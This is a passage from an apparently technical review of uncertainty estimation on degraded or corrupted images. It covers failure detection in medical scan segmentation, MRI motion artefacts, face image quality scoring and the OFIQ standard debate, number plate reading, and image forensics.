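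Occlusion may work differently. If a black patch hides the tumour, the network may confidently label the area as background, which makes up 99% of the pixels in an average slice. Class imbalance can similarly lead a classifier to answer "healthy" with high confidence.

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared ways of detecting poor segmentations on six sets of scans. One set contained real brain tumour slices with four kinds of artificial damage: geometric distortion, uneven brightness, stripes and ghost images. A single network's entropy, averaged over the image, ranked the segmentations clearly better than random order only on the heart and prostate scans, not on the damaged brain slices.

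The method that did best overall trains five networks and averages the Dice score over every pair of their outlines, without using the pixel entropies. A low average signals a likely failure. Because Dice is relative to size, this treats small tumours more fairly. Two outlines that differ by one pixel in radius would have a Dice score of 0.95 on the large tumour above and 0.62 on the small one. Outlines from repeated dropout passes came a close second, so a hospital could compute this score from passes like those Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal ran. The method still fails when all the networks make the same mistake. In one kidney scan, they all outlined a mass outside the kidneys.

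Averaging the uncertainty map differently can also help. In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) tested ways of turning the map into one score on ten combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, including tissue slides, lung scans and street scenes. The plain average was close to guessing at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones in six of the ten, and it ranked last for finding bad outlines. The best score for finding bad outlines averages only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the predicted object contains. In the example above, it would give 0.5 for the small tumour and 0.11 for the large one, so the failure would rank first.

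The best uncertainty score depended on the purpose. One score averages uncertainty within each predicted type of object and gives larger types more weight. It was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images but did poorly at finding bad outlines, because the errors were often in small objects. Zenk and colleagues found a similar difference. On most of their datasets, a detector based on feature distance was the best at spotting unfamiliar scans but not at spotting failed outlines. A hospital therefore has to decide whether to catch poor scans or poor outlines before it chooses a score.

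Scores averaged over the predicted object cannot be computed when the network misses a structure completely, because there is no region to average over. Missing a tumour completely is the most dangerous error. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of segmentation across several types of scan, leaves such cases out of its detection scores and counts them separately as undetectable failures.

### Real head movement

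Real movement damages an MRI scan differently from a photograph. The scanner measures the strength of wave patterns across the head, one group after another, and a computer then combines the measurements into an image. If the patient moves halfway through, the early and late measurements are taken with the head in different positions. This can cause ripples and ghost copies of the skull as well as blur. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal imitated movement by smearing the finished image along a line of 3 to 13 pixels, which produces only the blur.

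Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, used scans affected by real movement. They outlined the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Their ensemble averages the probabilities from three existing programs that differ in method and training data. To get a single score that the large background can't dominate, they averaged the uncertainty over the area marked by any of the programs, plus a one-pixel margin in each direction.

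The scans came from MR-ART, a public collection of scans from healthy volunteers. Each volunteer lay still for one scan, nodded five times during another and ten times during a third. Neuroradiologists who didn't know which scan was which graded them as good, medium or bad, where bad meant unusable for diagnosis. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues analysed scans from 100 of the volunteers.

Uncertainty rose as the grade got worse. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match perfectly, was between 0.30 and 0.36 for three measures of uncertainty and was highest for entropy. Bad scans had clearly higher uncertainty than medium ones from the same person. Medium scans did not differ significantly from good ones (p = 0.18), but only 37 volunteers had both, so the test could have missed a small difference.

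Uncertainty's failure to distinguish good scans from medium ones may not matter much, because only the unusable scans need repeating. The weak correlation is a bigger problem because it means that uncertainty overlaps a lot between grades, and Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues didn't report how many bad scans a threshold would catch. They also couldn't test whether uncertainty identified the wrong outlines among the scans with motion, because MR-ART has no hand-drawn outlines for comparison.

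The researchers did test that on other scans, from 59 people whose hippocampi experts had outlined by hand. Some of these people were healthy, and the others had dementia, epilepsy or suspected memory problems. The researchers counted a Dice score below 0.82 as a failure. An entropy threshold caught 91.7% of the failures, and 44.2% of the scans it flagged were real failures, so reviewing the flagged scans would take considerable work. The researchers hadn't selected these scans for movement. They set a separate threshold for each group using 30% of its outlines, which for the eight epilepsy patients means about five hippocampi.

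The movement in MR-ART was real but deliberate. *DIMA* (2025), a paper on removing motion artefacts, points out that patients move unintentionally and often irregularly, so a score that works on nodding volunteers might do worse in a clinic. Patients also differ from healthy volunteers in anatomy. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues expected the programs to disagree more on a hippocampus shrunken by disease, which would make it hard to tell whether disease or a poor scan had caused the disagreement. Their evidence was mixed. Adding all the uncertainty measures and the volumes from each program modestly improved the detection of Alzheimer's disease, from an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87, but adding any one uncertainty measure made no difference.

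A hospital that only wants to detect patient movement can use a purpose-built detector. *Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in structural Brain MRI* (Nithianandam, 2026) describes one based on how sharply brightness changes from point to point. On MR-ART and a second collection, it classified up to 94% of scans correctly, and 89% when the scans came from sites that had supplied no training data. These accuracies aren't directly comparable with a rank correlation, but they suggest that the scans contain much more evidence of movement than the segmentation uncertainty reflects.

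### From simulated defects to real ones

*A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation* (Shaw, Sudre and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest comparison of simulated and real scan defects. The researchers trained networks to outline grey matter (the brain's outer layer and other tissue rich in nerve cells) and to predict a separate uncertainty for each type of defect. They started with clean training scans and added noise, stripes, blur, movement and wrap-around errors to about half of them. They altered the scanner's raw frequency data (k-space) instead of the finished image because this produces more realistic ripples and ghosts.

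On 140 scans with simulated defects, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and Dice score was −0.85, so more uncertain scans tended to have worse outlines. For 40 real scans that had failed a visual quality check, a rater graded the outlines from 1 to 4 without seeing the scans or the uncertainty. The correlation between uncertainty and these grades was −0.75. The two correlations use different measures of quality, but uncertainty clearly still ranked the outlines well on scans with real defects. A standard measure of image noise had almost no correlation with the grades (−0.05).

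Uncertainty was less reliable as a general flag for scan quality. It was higher on average for real defective scans than for clean ones, but the two groups overlapped. Shaw and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to the quality labels, since inspectors may reject a scan for a defect in the neck or outside the skull that doesn't touch the grey matter. The network may still outline the grey matter well on such a scan, in which case low uncertainty is correct. They also found that the part of the uncertainty representing the difficulty of the task itself fell under heavy noise, as the network went back to its default answer. Their network had a separate estimate for noise to compensate for this, but an ordinary network doesn't.

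This result is more encouraging than the table of eight corruptions, but these networks were trained on the kinds of defect they were later tested on. Attention U-Net was trained on clean slices, altered only by flips and rotations. A developer who can list the likely defects may therefore get a usable warning by simulating them in training, though defects missing from the list remain a risk.

Research on repairing scans gives reason to distrust results from simulation alone. In *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025) used the same method to repair eight scans with severe real movement and eight with simulated movement that looked about equally bad. They then showed a rater all 64 pairs of one real and one simulated scan. In 75% of the pairs, the real scan had clearly more damage left, and in the rest the two were similar. Simulations usually treat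 the head as a rigid object and leave out the pulsing of the brain and the way movement disturbs the magnetic field. Wang and colleagues still consider simulation useful for comparing methods.

Two studies from 2026 got different results with simulated and real artefacts. The network in *NIMARC-MRI* (2026) removed simulated movement from abdominal scans well but did not significantly improve real ones, whose average rating was 4.04 without correction and 4.06 with it. The real scans were already rated good, so there was little to improve. *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss Driven Deep Learning Framework* (2026) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on simulated artefacts and the other on real ones. The network trained on real artefacts restored scans more accurately at both hospitals that had clean versions for comparison.

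More realistic simulation doesn't always help. *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses* (2024) describes detectors trained first on simulated defects and then on real hospital scans. Its simulated movement is simple, and the same team had earlier found that altering the wave measurements instead did not significantly improve movement detection. A rough simulation may be enough to start training a detector, even if it gives a poor estimate of how well the finished system will work.

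The evidence on scans with missing data so far comes mostly from example images. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) proposes ending a scan early once the uncertainty of a measurement, such as how much blood the heart pumps per beat, is small enough. Uncertainty fell as the scanner collected more data, and high uncertainty went with visible artefacts and poor outlines in the examples shown.

None of these studies tests whether real blur or signal loss reverses the ranking of outlines, as the simulated versions seemed to. Testing this would require hand-drawn outlines for people scanned both with and without the defect, and enough failed outlines of each kind that the result doesn't depend on a single slice.

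## Face recognition, where uncertainty serves as an image quality score

Tests of face recognition systems can include hundreds of thousands of images and many failures, because researchers only need to know whether two photographs show the same person. To judge an outline on a brain scan, they need an expert's outline to compare it with. Face recognition software already gives each photograph a quality score, and an operator can retake or reject the ones that score too low.

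A face recognition network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face. FaceNet, a network from 2015, uses 128 numbers, and ArcFace, from 2019, uses 512. To compare photographs a and b, the system usually calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{x_a\cdot x_b}{\|x_a\|\,\|x_b\|}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The system declares a match when the similarity is above a threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, so an FNMR is hard to interpret without the FMR at the same threshold.

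A deployed face recognition network processes images of people who weren't in its training data, and it outputs an embedding instead of a probability for each known person. Researchers can't calculate predictive entropy without those probabilities, so they look for signs of uncertainty in the embedding itself.

### Quality as usefulness

Ngan (2021) explains in *NIST FRVT Quality Assessment* that "quality" has three meanings in ISO/IEC 29794-1, the general standard for biometric samples. Character is the quality of the source, such as the face itself. Fidelity is how closely the sample resembles its source. Utility is how much the sample is likely to help or harm the system's accuracy.

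Face recognition researchers mostly use "image quality" to mean utility, which is how well an image will match other photographs of the same person. A sharp portrait taken from the side has high fidelity but may not match a passport photograph, while a heavily compressed frontal portrait may match easily. People also don't know exactly which features a network relies on, so their opinion of a photograph may not reliably predict how well it will match.

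Grother (2021), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends testing quality scores on false non-matches. Most false matches occur because two people look alike, so they can occur even with excellent photographs. False non-matches can result from poor image quality, but also from ageing, injury and facial hair. A test can rule out ageing by using photographs taken close together in time.

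### SER-FIQ and disagreement between embeddings

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *SER-FIQ*, measure quality with Monte Carlo dropout. They pass a photograph through the network 100 times, with different units switched off each time, and get 100 slightly different embeddings. The closer these are to one another, the higher the score q:

$$q=\frac{2}{1+e^{\bar d}},\qquad \bar d=\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

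Here m is the number of passes and d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. With 100 passes there are 4,950 pairs, and d̄ is almost exactly their mean distance. Identical embeddings give a score of 1. A mean distance of 0.1 gives 2/(1 + 1.105), or about 0.95, and a mean distance of 0.5 gives 2/(1 + 1.649), or about 0.76.

The formula fits the distances onto a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps their order. A score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of a correct match, so a developer still has to find a suitable threshold by testing.

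The method needs no photographs with quality labels, but it does need a network trained with dropout. For networks trained without it, Terhörst and colleagues train a small extra network on top. To save time, they rerun only the last two layers of the recognition network.

### Error-versus-discard curves

Researchers test a quality score by discarding the photographs with the lowest scores and recalculating the FNMR on the rest. Plotting the FNMR against the share discarded gives an error-versus-discard curve. The test is selective prediction applied to pairs of photographs, and it shows whether the score picks out wrong answers.

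*NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) gives an example of eight same-person pairs with quality scores from 27 to 97. The three pairs that fail to match have scores of 27, 32 and 74.

| Photographs discarded | Pairs left | False non-matches left | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
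| 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

A perfect quality score would have ranked the three failures lowest, so discarding three photographs would have brought the FNMR to zero. Here, the failure with a score of 74 remains until six of the eight photographs have been discarded.

Terhörst and colleagues drew such curves for two collections that vary widely in lighting, focus, pose and occlusion. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and Adience has 26,580 photographs of more than 2,284 people. They compared SER-FIQ with six other scores, including three general measures of image quality, BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE.

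Discarding the photographs that the general measures rated worst increased the error in most cases. These measures don't account for pose, expression or anything covering the face, so they can rate a sharp side view that won't match above a blurred frontal view that would. SER-FIQ performed consistently on both collections, and when it used the same network that did the matching, it outperformed all six of the other methods by a large margin. *FunFace* (2026) reports a similar gap between BRISQUE and CR-FIQA, a newer score designed for recognition.

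One of the six competing methods, a commercial quality score from Neurotechnology, generally worked well with FaceNet, but discarding its lowest-rated photographs brought no improvement with the newer ArcFace. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that ArcFace could already handle the defects the product was trained to detect. A quality score can therefore become outdated when the recognition network improves.

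### MagFace, FROQ and the length of an embedding

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, although one is twice as long as the other. The length can therefore indicate image quality, and networks already tend to produce shorter embeddings for images unlike their training data.

MagFace, a training method from 2021, strengthens this tendency. It extends ArcFace's method, which trains a network to place each embedding closer to the centre of the same person's photographs than to anyone else's, by a fixed margin. MagFace uses a larger margin for longer embeddings but also favours length during training. Photographs that are easy to recognise therefore get long embeddings, and difficult ones get short embeddings. The length serves as the quality score and takes a single pass through the network to calculate.

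*FROQ* (Babnik, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to recognition networks that were not trained this way. It scores an image by averaging the lengths of the outputs of a few internal layers. To choose the layers, it uses 500 photographs, a third of them artificially degraded. A slower procedure first scores each photograph by flipping it, adding faint noise and blacking out small squares, then measuring how much the embedding changes. FROQ then selects the layers whose output lengths rank the photographs most similarly to those scores. This takes less than five minutes and picks four or five layers.

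The table compares five scores for AdaFace, a recent recognition network. Babnik and colleagues averaged the FNMR while discarding from 0% to 20% of the photographs, then divided by the FNMR with none discarded. A value of 1 means no improvement, and lower values are better. XQLFW is a version of LFW designed around differences in image quality.

| Score | Average over eight collections | XQLFW only | Time per photograph |
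|---|---|---|---|
| SER-FIQ | 0.819 | 0.809 | 118 ms |
| MagFace | 0.824 | 0.958 | 8 ms |
| FROQ | 0.788 | 0.753 | 11 ms |
| CR-FIQA | 0.766 | 0.833 | 9 ms |
| eDifFIQA(L) | 0.758 | 0.759 | 10 ms |

CR-FIQA and eDifFIQA(L) did best on average, but both require a separate quality model or special training. SER-FIQ is much slower than the others and no longer among the best. It brought almost no improvement on LFW, one of the collections in its original tests, with values between 0.98 and 1.00 for four recognition networks. However, LFW has only 3,000 same-person pairs in this comparison, and modern networks probably fail on few of them, so a few pairs may have determined that result. The same caution applies to MagFace's poor result on XQLFW, which also has 3,000 same-person pairs.

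FROQ depends heavily on the degraded photographs in its calibration set. Without them, its average worsened from 0.788 to 0.861. The method can apparently find the layers that respond to quality only if the calibration photographs vary enough in quality.

### Compressed faces

Passport systems store photographs as JPEG or JPEG2000 files, and some countries let applicants submit their own. File size doesn't reliably show how much compression has damaged a photograph, because someone may have compressed it and then saved it in another format. In *Deep Learning-based Compression Detection for explainable Face Image Quality Assessment*, Jonientz, Merkle and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a network on about 3 million compressed photographs to detect the damage from the pixels.

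The detector distinguished compressed photographs from uncompressed ones with an error rate of 2% on upright faces and 3.4% on a set that included rotated faces. The threshold was set so that both kinds of error were equally common.

The compression score was much worse at predicting failed matches. Jonientz and colleagues tested this on 483,144 photographs of 9,131 people, with the matching threshold set to give a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 10%. Discarding the 10% with the worst compression scores lowered the FNMR to about 8% for two open-source recognition systems, and by less for two commercial ones. Using MagFace scores instead lowered it to about 6%.

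Out of 1,000 same-person comparisons, 100 fail before any are removed. If the detector removes 100 comparisons and 8% of the remaining 900 fail, 72 failures are left, so 28 of the 100 removed were failures. MagFace would remove 46 failures, and random removal about 10. Both scores are useful, but more than half of the comparisons removed by MagFace, the better of the two, would have matched.

Jonientz and colleagues consider the comparison with MagFace unfair, because the photographs had many kinds of defect and their detector responds to only one. Unlike MagFace, the detector can show an operator what is wrong with a picture. Its curves flattened after about 15% of the photographs had been removed, which suggests either that moderate compression does little harm or that the collection contained few badly compressed pictures.

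Andreas, Schlett and Busch (2026) tested far stronger compression in *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes*. They wanted to fit a portrait into a printed barcode so that temporary travel documents without a chip would work at automated border gates. An uncompressed colour image of 112 by 112 pixels takes up 37,632 bytes, about 37 times the 1,024-byte limit.

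The researchers compressed 2,638 frontal portraits in seven formats and compared them with uncompressed photographs of the same people. The first comparison included photographs from all angles. The second used only frontal photographs, as at a border gate, and a much stricter matching threshold, so the two columns of errors are not comparable.

| Format of the portrait | False non-matches, all angles (39,857 pairs) | False non-matches, frontal only (6,968 pairs) |
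|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 4 | 32 |
| JPEG AI | 6 | 5 |
| AVIF | 6 | 20 |
| WebP | 6 | 29 |
| JPEG XL | 7 | 56 |
| JPEG | 34 | 22 |

AdaFace still matched nearly all of the compressed portraits, even though they had lost their skin texture and much of the detail in the eyes. In almost every format, the best results came from applying a 3 by 3 box blur before compression, usually only outside the central part of the face. The blur reduces the amount of fine detail the file has to store for unimportant areas.

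In the frontal test, four formats produced fewer errors than the uncompressed portraits. Andreas and colleagues attribute this to compression removing noise. Compression made the most similar pairs of different people less alike, so a lower threshold gave the same FMR. But only eight false matches determined each threshold, so the improvement may be partly luck. The originals were also good portraits taken under controlled conditions, whereas a blurred surveillance picture has less detail to lose.

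### Recognition quality and human judgment

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, compared quality scores with human ratings. They collected 5,004 face images from surveillance cameras in offices, outdoors and on roads, and had at least 25 people rate each one. The rank correlation with ratings of overall quality was 0.47 for SER-FIQ and 0.59 for SDD-FIQA, both designed for recognition, but 0.94 for DSL-FIQA, which predicts how good a face image looks.

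The comparison puts SER-FIQ at a disadvantage, because Jiang and colleagues retrained every other method except NIQE on the human ratings, and SER-FIQ doesn't learn from ratings. NIQE had a correlation of almost zero. Still, SDD-FIQA did poorly even after retraining, which supports the researchers' view that recognition quality differs from visual quality. They point out that modern networks can recognise faces in pictures that look bad to people.

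SER-FIQ scores may still predict whether recognition software can use an image, even if they correlate poorly with human opinion. The low correlation matters when a person has to check a doubtful match. A high score means the software can probably use the image, but the same face may be too blurred for the reviewer to compare by eye.

Enhancement can also make a face look sharper but resemble the person less, because it can add invented details. Many surveillance cameras, including those in this study, automatically enhance faces in poor conditions.

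### OFIQ and the international standard

Face image quality has had its own standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, since April 2025. The German Federal Office for Information Security developed the standard's reference software, Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, helps maintain it. According to Busch's *Face Image Quality Assessment*, OFIQ gives each photograph a unified score from 0 to 100. It also scores components such as focus, lighting and pose separately, so a photographer can see what to correct. One of these component scores comes from the compression detector of Jonientz and colleagues.

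Accounts of the unified score differ. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* reports that 27 factors go into the score. Andreas and colleagues, who used the software, write that the model behind it is based on MagFace. Jonientz and colleagues, some of whom work on OFIQ, likewise describe an algorithm that extracts the unified score in addition to the components. The two technical accounts are more reliable, and the 27 factors may be the components.

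If so, the unified score is essentially the length of an embedding from one network, and it can be low when no component score explains why. Border agencies match faces with other networks, so they don't get the benefit Terhörst and colleagues found from using the same network for matching and quality scoring.

### NIST's evaluation

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests quality scores by comparing webcam pictures taken at airport arrivals with good visa-style portraits, using 15 accurate recognition algorithms from different developers. NIST sets the matching threshold to give a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%, then discards the 1% or 5% of webcam pictures with the lowest quality scores. If the scores were perfect, discarding 1% would bring the FNMR to zero. In practice, some pictures that fail to match get good scores.

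The scores are better at finding the very worst pictures than other poor ones. They reduce errors by a larger proportion when only 0.5% of comparisons initially fail than when 5% do. Yang reports that the version of the unified score used in OFIQ did best of three from the same developer.

Any such filter is wasteful when failures are rare. If 1% of comparisons fail and an agency rejects 5% of photographs, at least four out of five rejected photographs would have matched. NIST also tests photographs from self-service kiosks and discards 20% of them. At the same failure rate, at least 19 out of 20 of those would have matched.

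Yang also reports a preliminary study in which the similarity of same-person pairs fell as the σ of Gaussian blur increased from less than 1% to 4% of the distance between the eyes. For a face with 100 pixels between the eyes, 4% is a σ of 4 pixels. Blur therefore still affects recognition, though a lower similarity causes an error only if it falls below the threshold.

### The Homeland Security study and the reply

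The US Department of Homeland Security tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems. Yevgeniy Sirotin, Jerry Tipton, John Howard and Arun Vemury, who wrote the study, found that the unified score had "extremely limited utility" for the department's purposes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*.

The commercial systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ rated as very poor, and filtering by the score did not substantially reduce errors. In some cases, taking another photograph took extra time without significantly improving quality. The researchers still thought the score might help in choosing the best of several pictures of the same person.

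Christoph Busch, a researcher at Hochschule Darmstadt who helped develop OFIQ, responded at a user meeting in January 2026 that the size of the dataset and the choice of recognition systems make the study less relevant to OFIQ's users, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*. Busch also said that OFIQ is the best algorithm in NIST's tests at predicting low match scores.

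Both sides can be right, because NIST's comparison ranks quality scores against one another, and even the best may prevent too few errors to justify the extra photographs. The objection about the dataset is reasonable, because a small test contains few false non-matches. It is weaker against the finding that poorly rated faces usually matched, if the test included enough such faces. That finding resembles the earlier failure of Neurotechnology's score with ArcFace. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) also cites tests by NIST, Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency in which poor scores didn't always predict failed matches.

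Poor photographs still cause errors. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool*, a Homeland Security representative attributed 75% of observed errors to problems with image capture. This doesn't contradict the OFIQ study, because most errors can come from poor pictures even if most poor pictures match. Also, if a camera captures no usable face, there may be nothing to score.

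The discard curve leaves out the work that follows a discarded image. Wayman (2022), of Homeland Security's biometrics office, lists the assumptions behind the curve, including that the operator's rules allow samples to be discarded. A border officer who discards a photograph still has to deal with the traveller, by taking another picture or checking the passport by hand.

Grother considers a quality score most useful when only one sample exists, as when someone applies for an identity card. The office has nothing to compare the new photograph with, and a poor one could cause failed matches for as long as the card is valid. A score is less useful at a border gate, where the system can try to match the photograph and take another if the match fails.

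## Number plates and image forensics with low-quality evidence

Border officers and people who send pictures of receipts to an app can often retake a bad photograph. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026), which describes a blur check for such apps, argues that asking for a new picture is usually better than guessing at an unreadable one. A detective with one frame from a petrol station's camera can't get another once the car has gone, and discarding that frame may mean losing the only evidence.

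Police need software mainly for number plates that nobody can read, so a person can't check the software's answer by looking at the frame. The predicted uncertainty may be the only sign that a character is wrong.

### Unreadable number plates

In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition*, Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested how well predicted uncertainty warns of poor input. They generated 110,000 synthetic Czech plates and shrank each to about 15 by 64 pixels. They trained a network to read the seven characters, then tested it on plates with stronger damage from Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white), and horizontal or vertical motion blur.

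They compared a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout with 10% or 40% of the units switched off, and BatchEnsemble, a less computationally demanding ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Each method made five predictions per plate, and they used the standard deviation of the five as each character's uncertainty.

The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well uncertainty found the wrong characters. Precision is the share of flagged characters that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong characters that get flagged. The numbers of right and wrong characters were balanced, so guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The table covers only strong damage, around the point where the plates become unreadable.

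| Method | Salt-and-pepper noise | Gaussian noise | Horizontal blur | Vertical blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.453 | 0.443 | 0.537 | 0.513 |
| Dropout, 10% | 0.625 | 0.652 | 0.586 | 0.717 |
| Dropout, 40% | 0.511 | 0.507 | 0.539 | 0.703 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.544 | 0.667 | 0.574 | 0.623 |

Under light salt-and-pepper noise, the model with 10% dropout scored about 0.96 for finding errors. Schirrmacher and colleagues conclude that uncertainty reliably finds wrong predictions, which is true for light damage but overstates its reliability on the plates that police most need help with. They note that real damage may be milder than their hardest cases. On real photographs from a Chinese car park, with training pictures from the same collection, the model with 10% dropout read 99.9% of characters correctly and scored 0.993 for finding errors.

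More dropout passes made the readings more accurate but the uncertainty less useful for detecting errors. With 40% dropout, going from 5 passes to 50 raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 80.2% to 82.5%, but lowered the error-detection score from 0.511 to 0.455. Schirrmacher and colleagues suspect that the extra passes correct some characters without removing the disagreement between passes, so more correct readings have high uncertainty. They recommend few passes and little dropout for police work, and more of both for automatic systems that mostly process readable plates.

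### What went wrong with horizontal blur

In the dropout tests, misread characters had a median uncertainty above 0.3, except under horizontal blur. Schirrmacher and colleagues suggest 0.3 as a possible alarm threshold for automatic systems. They don't say why horizontal blur differed, but the way they calculated uncertainty may help explain it.

Suppose four passes give the character "8" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0. The standard deviation is 0.4, which triggers the alarm. If all five passes give a wrong "8" a probability of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0. It is also 0 if every pass splits its probability evenly between "8" and "B", even though an even split indicates high uncertainty. Predictive entropy would detect the even split, but it would also miss the case where all five passes give the same wrong character a high probability.

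Horizontal blur could easily produce such agreement. Seven characters on a plate 64 pixels wide have at most nine pixels each, so a blur seven pixels long smears each character into its neighbours. The mixture may resemble another character, and every pass may then read it the same way. Vertical blur mixes a character only with itself and the empty margins above and below.

A second experiment partly supports this. Schirrmacher and colleagues trained another network to read the plate and reconstruct a sharp, enlarged image of it at the same time. With 10% dropout, the error-detection score under horizontal blur rose from 0.586 to 0.757, the largest gain for any of the four kinds of damage, and average accuracy under that blur rose from 29.5% to 54.9%. The blurred plates must therefore have contained information that the first network didn't use, so some of the missing warnings were due to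 the network rather than the images.

### Traces that compression erases

Investigators also need to know whether a picture is genuine. Someone who pastes an object into a photograph usually has to resize it, and the software calculates new pixels from the old ones. For example, enlarging a row of pixels with values 10, 20, 40 to twice its size gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, in which every second pixel is the average of its neighbours. Detectors search for regularities like this, which people can't see.

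JPEG compression can erase such traces. In a smooth patch, a checkerboard trace that alternates one brightness level above and below the average has a strength of about 6.6 in JPEG's highest-frequency component. At quality 90, JPEG rounds that component to the nearest multiple of 20, so the trace becomes zero. Dodge and Karam's object classifiers still worked at far lower quality settings, so compression that is harmless for recognising objects can destroy the evidence a manipulation detector needs.

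In *Toward Reliable Models for Authenticating Multimedia Content*, Maier, Lorch and Riess (2020) built a Bayesian neural network to detect whether an image had been resized. Like the SVI method that Ovadia and colleagues tested, it learns a range of values for each weight. They trained it on uncompressed photographs, some of them resized to between 0.9 and 1.45 times their original size. It classified 97.4% of familiar test patches correctly, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary network. When the resizing factor was outside the training range, the ordinary network's accuracy varied widely, but its average confidence stayed at about 0.9 or higher.

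Maier and colleagues then recompressed the test images at quality 85 and 50. As compression increased, the Bayesian network's average probability for "resized" fell, and its predictions varied more across 50 random draws of its weights. The reported curves are averaged over 128 patches, so they show only average uncertainty.

Part of the rise also follows from arithmetic. If probabilities between 0 and 1 have an average of p, their standard deviation σ can't exceed a limit:

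$$\sigma \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The spread can be at most 0.10 when the average p is 0.99, but it can reach 0.5 when p is 0.5. A network's draws can therefore vary more as their average falls from near certainty towards the middle. If compression erased the trace of resizing so thoroughly that every draw came out as "not resized", the spread would shrink again, and an edited picture would pass as untouched with no warning.

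### Detecting a second compression

A photograph that someone has opened, edited and saved again has usually gone through JPEG compression twice. The second compression rounds the stored numbers again, which changes how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in them. In *Reliable JPEG Forensics via Model Uncertainty*, Lorch, Maier and Riess fed these digit counts to a simple classifier with a probability distribution for each weight. Across 90 combinations of first and second quality factors, the classifier distinguished single from double compression with 97% accuracy.

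They also tested whether the variance between 100 draws of the weights revealed images with unfamiliar compression settings. The AUROC was 1.00 when the second quality factor differed from the one in training and 0.91 when the first did. The lower figure matters more in practice because an analyst can look up the rounding steps of the latest compression in the JPEG file, but not those of the earlier one.

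Looking up the steps is not a complete safeguard. When Lorch and colleagues changed a single step by 1, the average variance rose from 0.004 to 0.120, almost half of the maximum of 0.25. Accuracy fell as they changed more steps, and a standard classifier without uncertainty did no better than guessing with five changed. In another test, they kept the steps identical but used a faster, less exact version of the JPEG calculation. Accuracy dropped to 53% for one pair of quality factors. Images with lower variance were more often classified correctly, so uncertainty helped to pick out errors in this test.

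The method can miss strange images that lie far beyond one class, on the side away from the classifier's boundary. The boundary between the two classes is flat, and the random draws tilt it only slightly. Every draw therefore puts these images on the same side, so the variance is close to zero however strange they are.

### Which camera took the picture?

Cameras also leave faint processing patterns that can link a photograph to a camera model. Pan, Maier and colleagues, in *Reliable Camera Model Identification Through Uncertainty Estimation*, trained networks to recognise five camera models from small patches. On clean patches, a single network was 98.7% accurate, an ensemble of five was 99.4% accurate and a Bayesian network was 97.4% accurate. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing correctly classified clean patches from damaged patches or patches from unknown smartphones.

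| Network and score | JPEG, quality 70 | Blur, σ = 1.1 | Gaussian noise | Unknown phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Bayesian network, entropy | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Bayesian network, epistemic part | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The ensemble detected unknown cameras better than the Bayesian network, which was better at detecting blur and compression. Enlarging the ensemble to 50 networks didn't improve its detection of blur or compression. Ovadia and colleagues mainly compared calibration and accuracy, not the detection of damage, so their apparently opposite findings may not conflict with these. The single network's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in its AUROC for noise over five runs.

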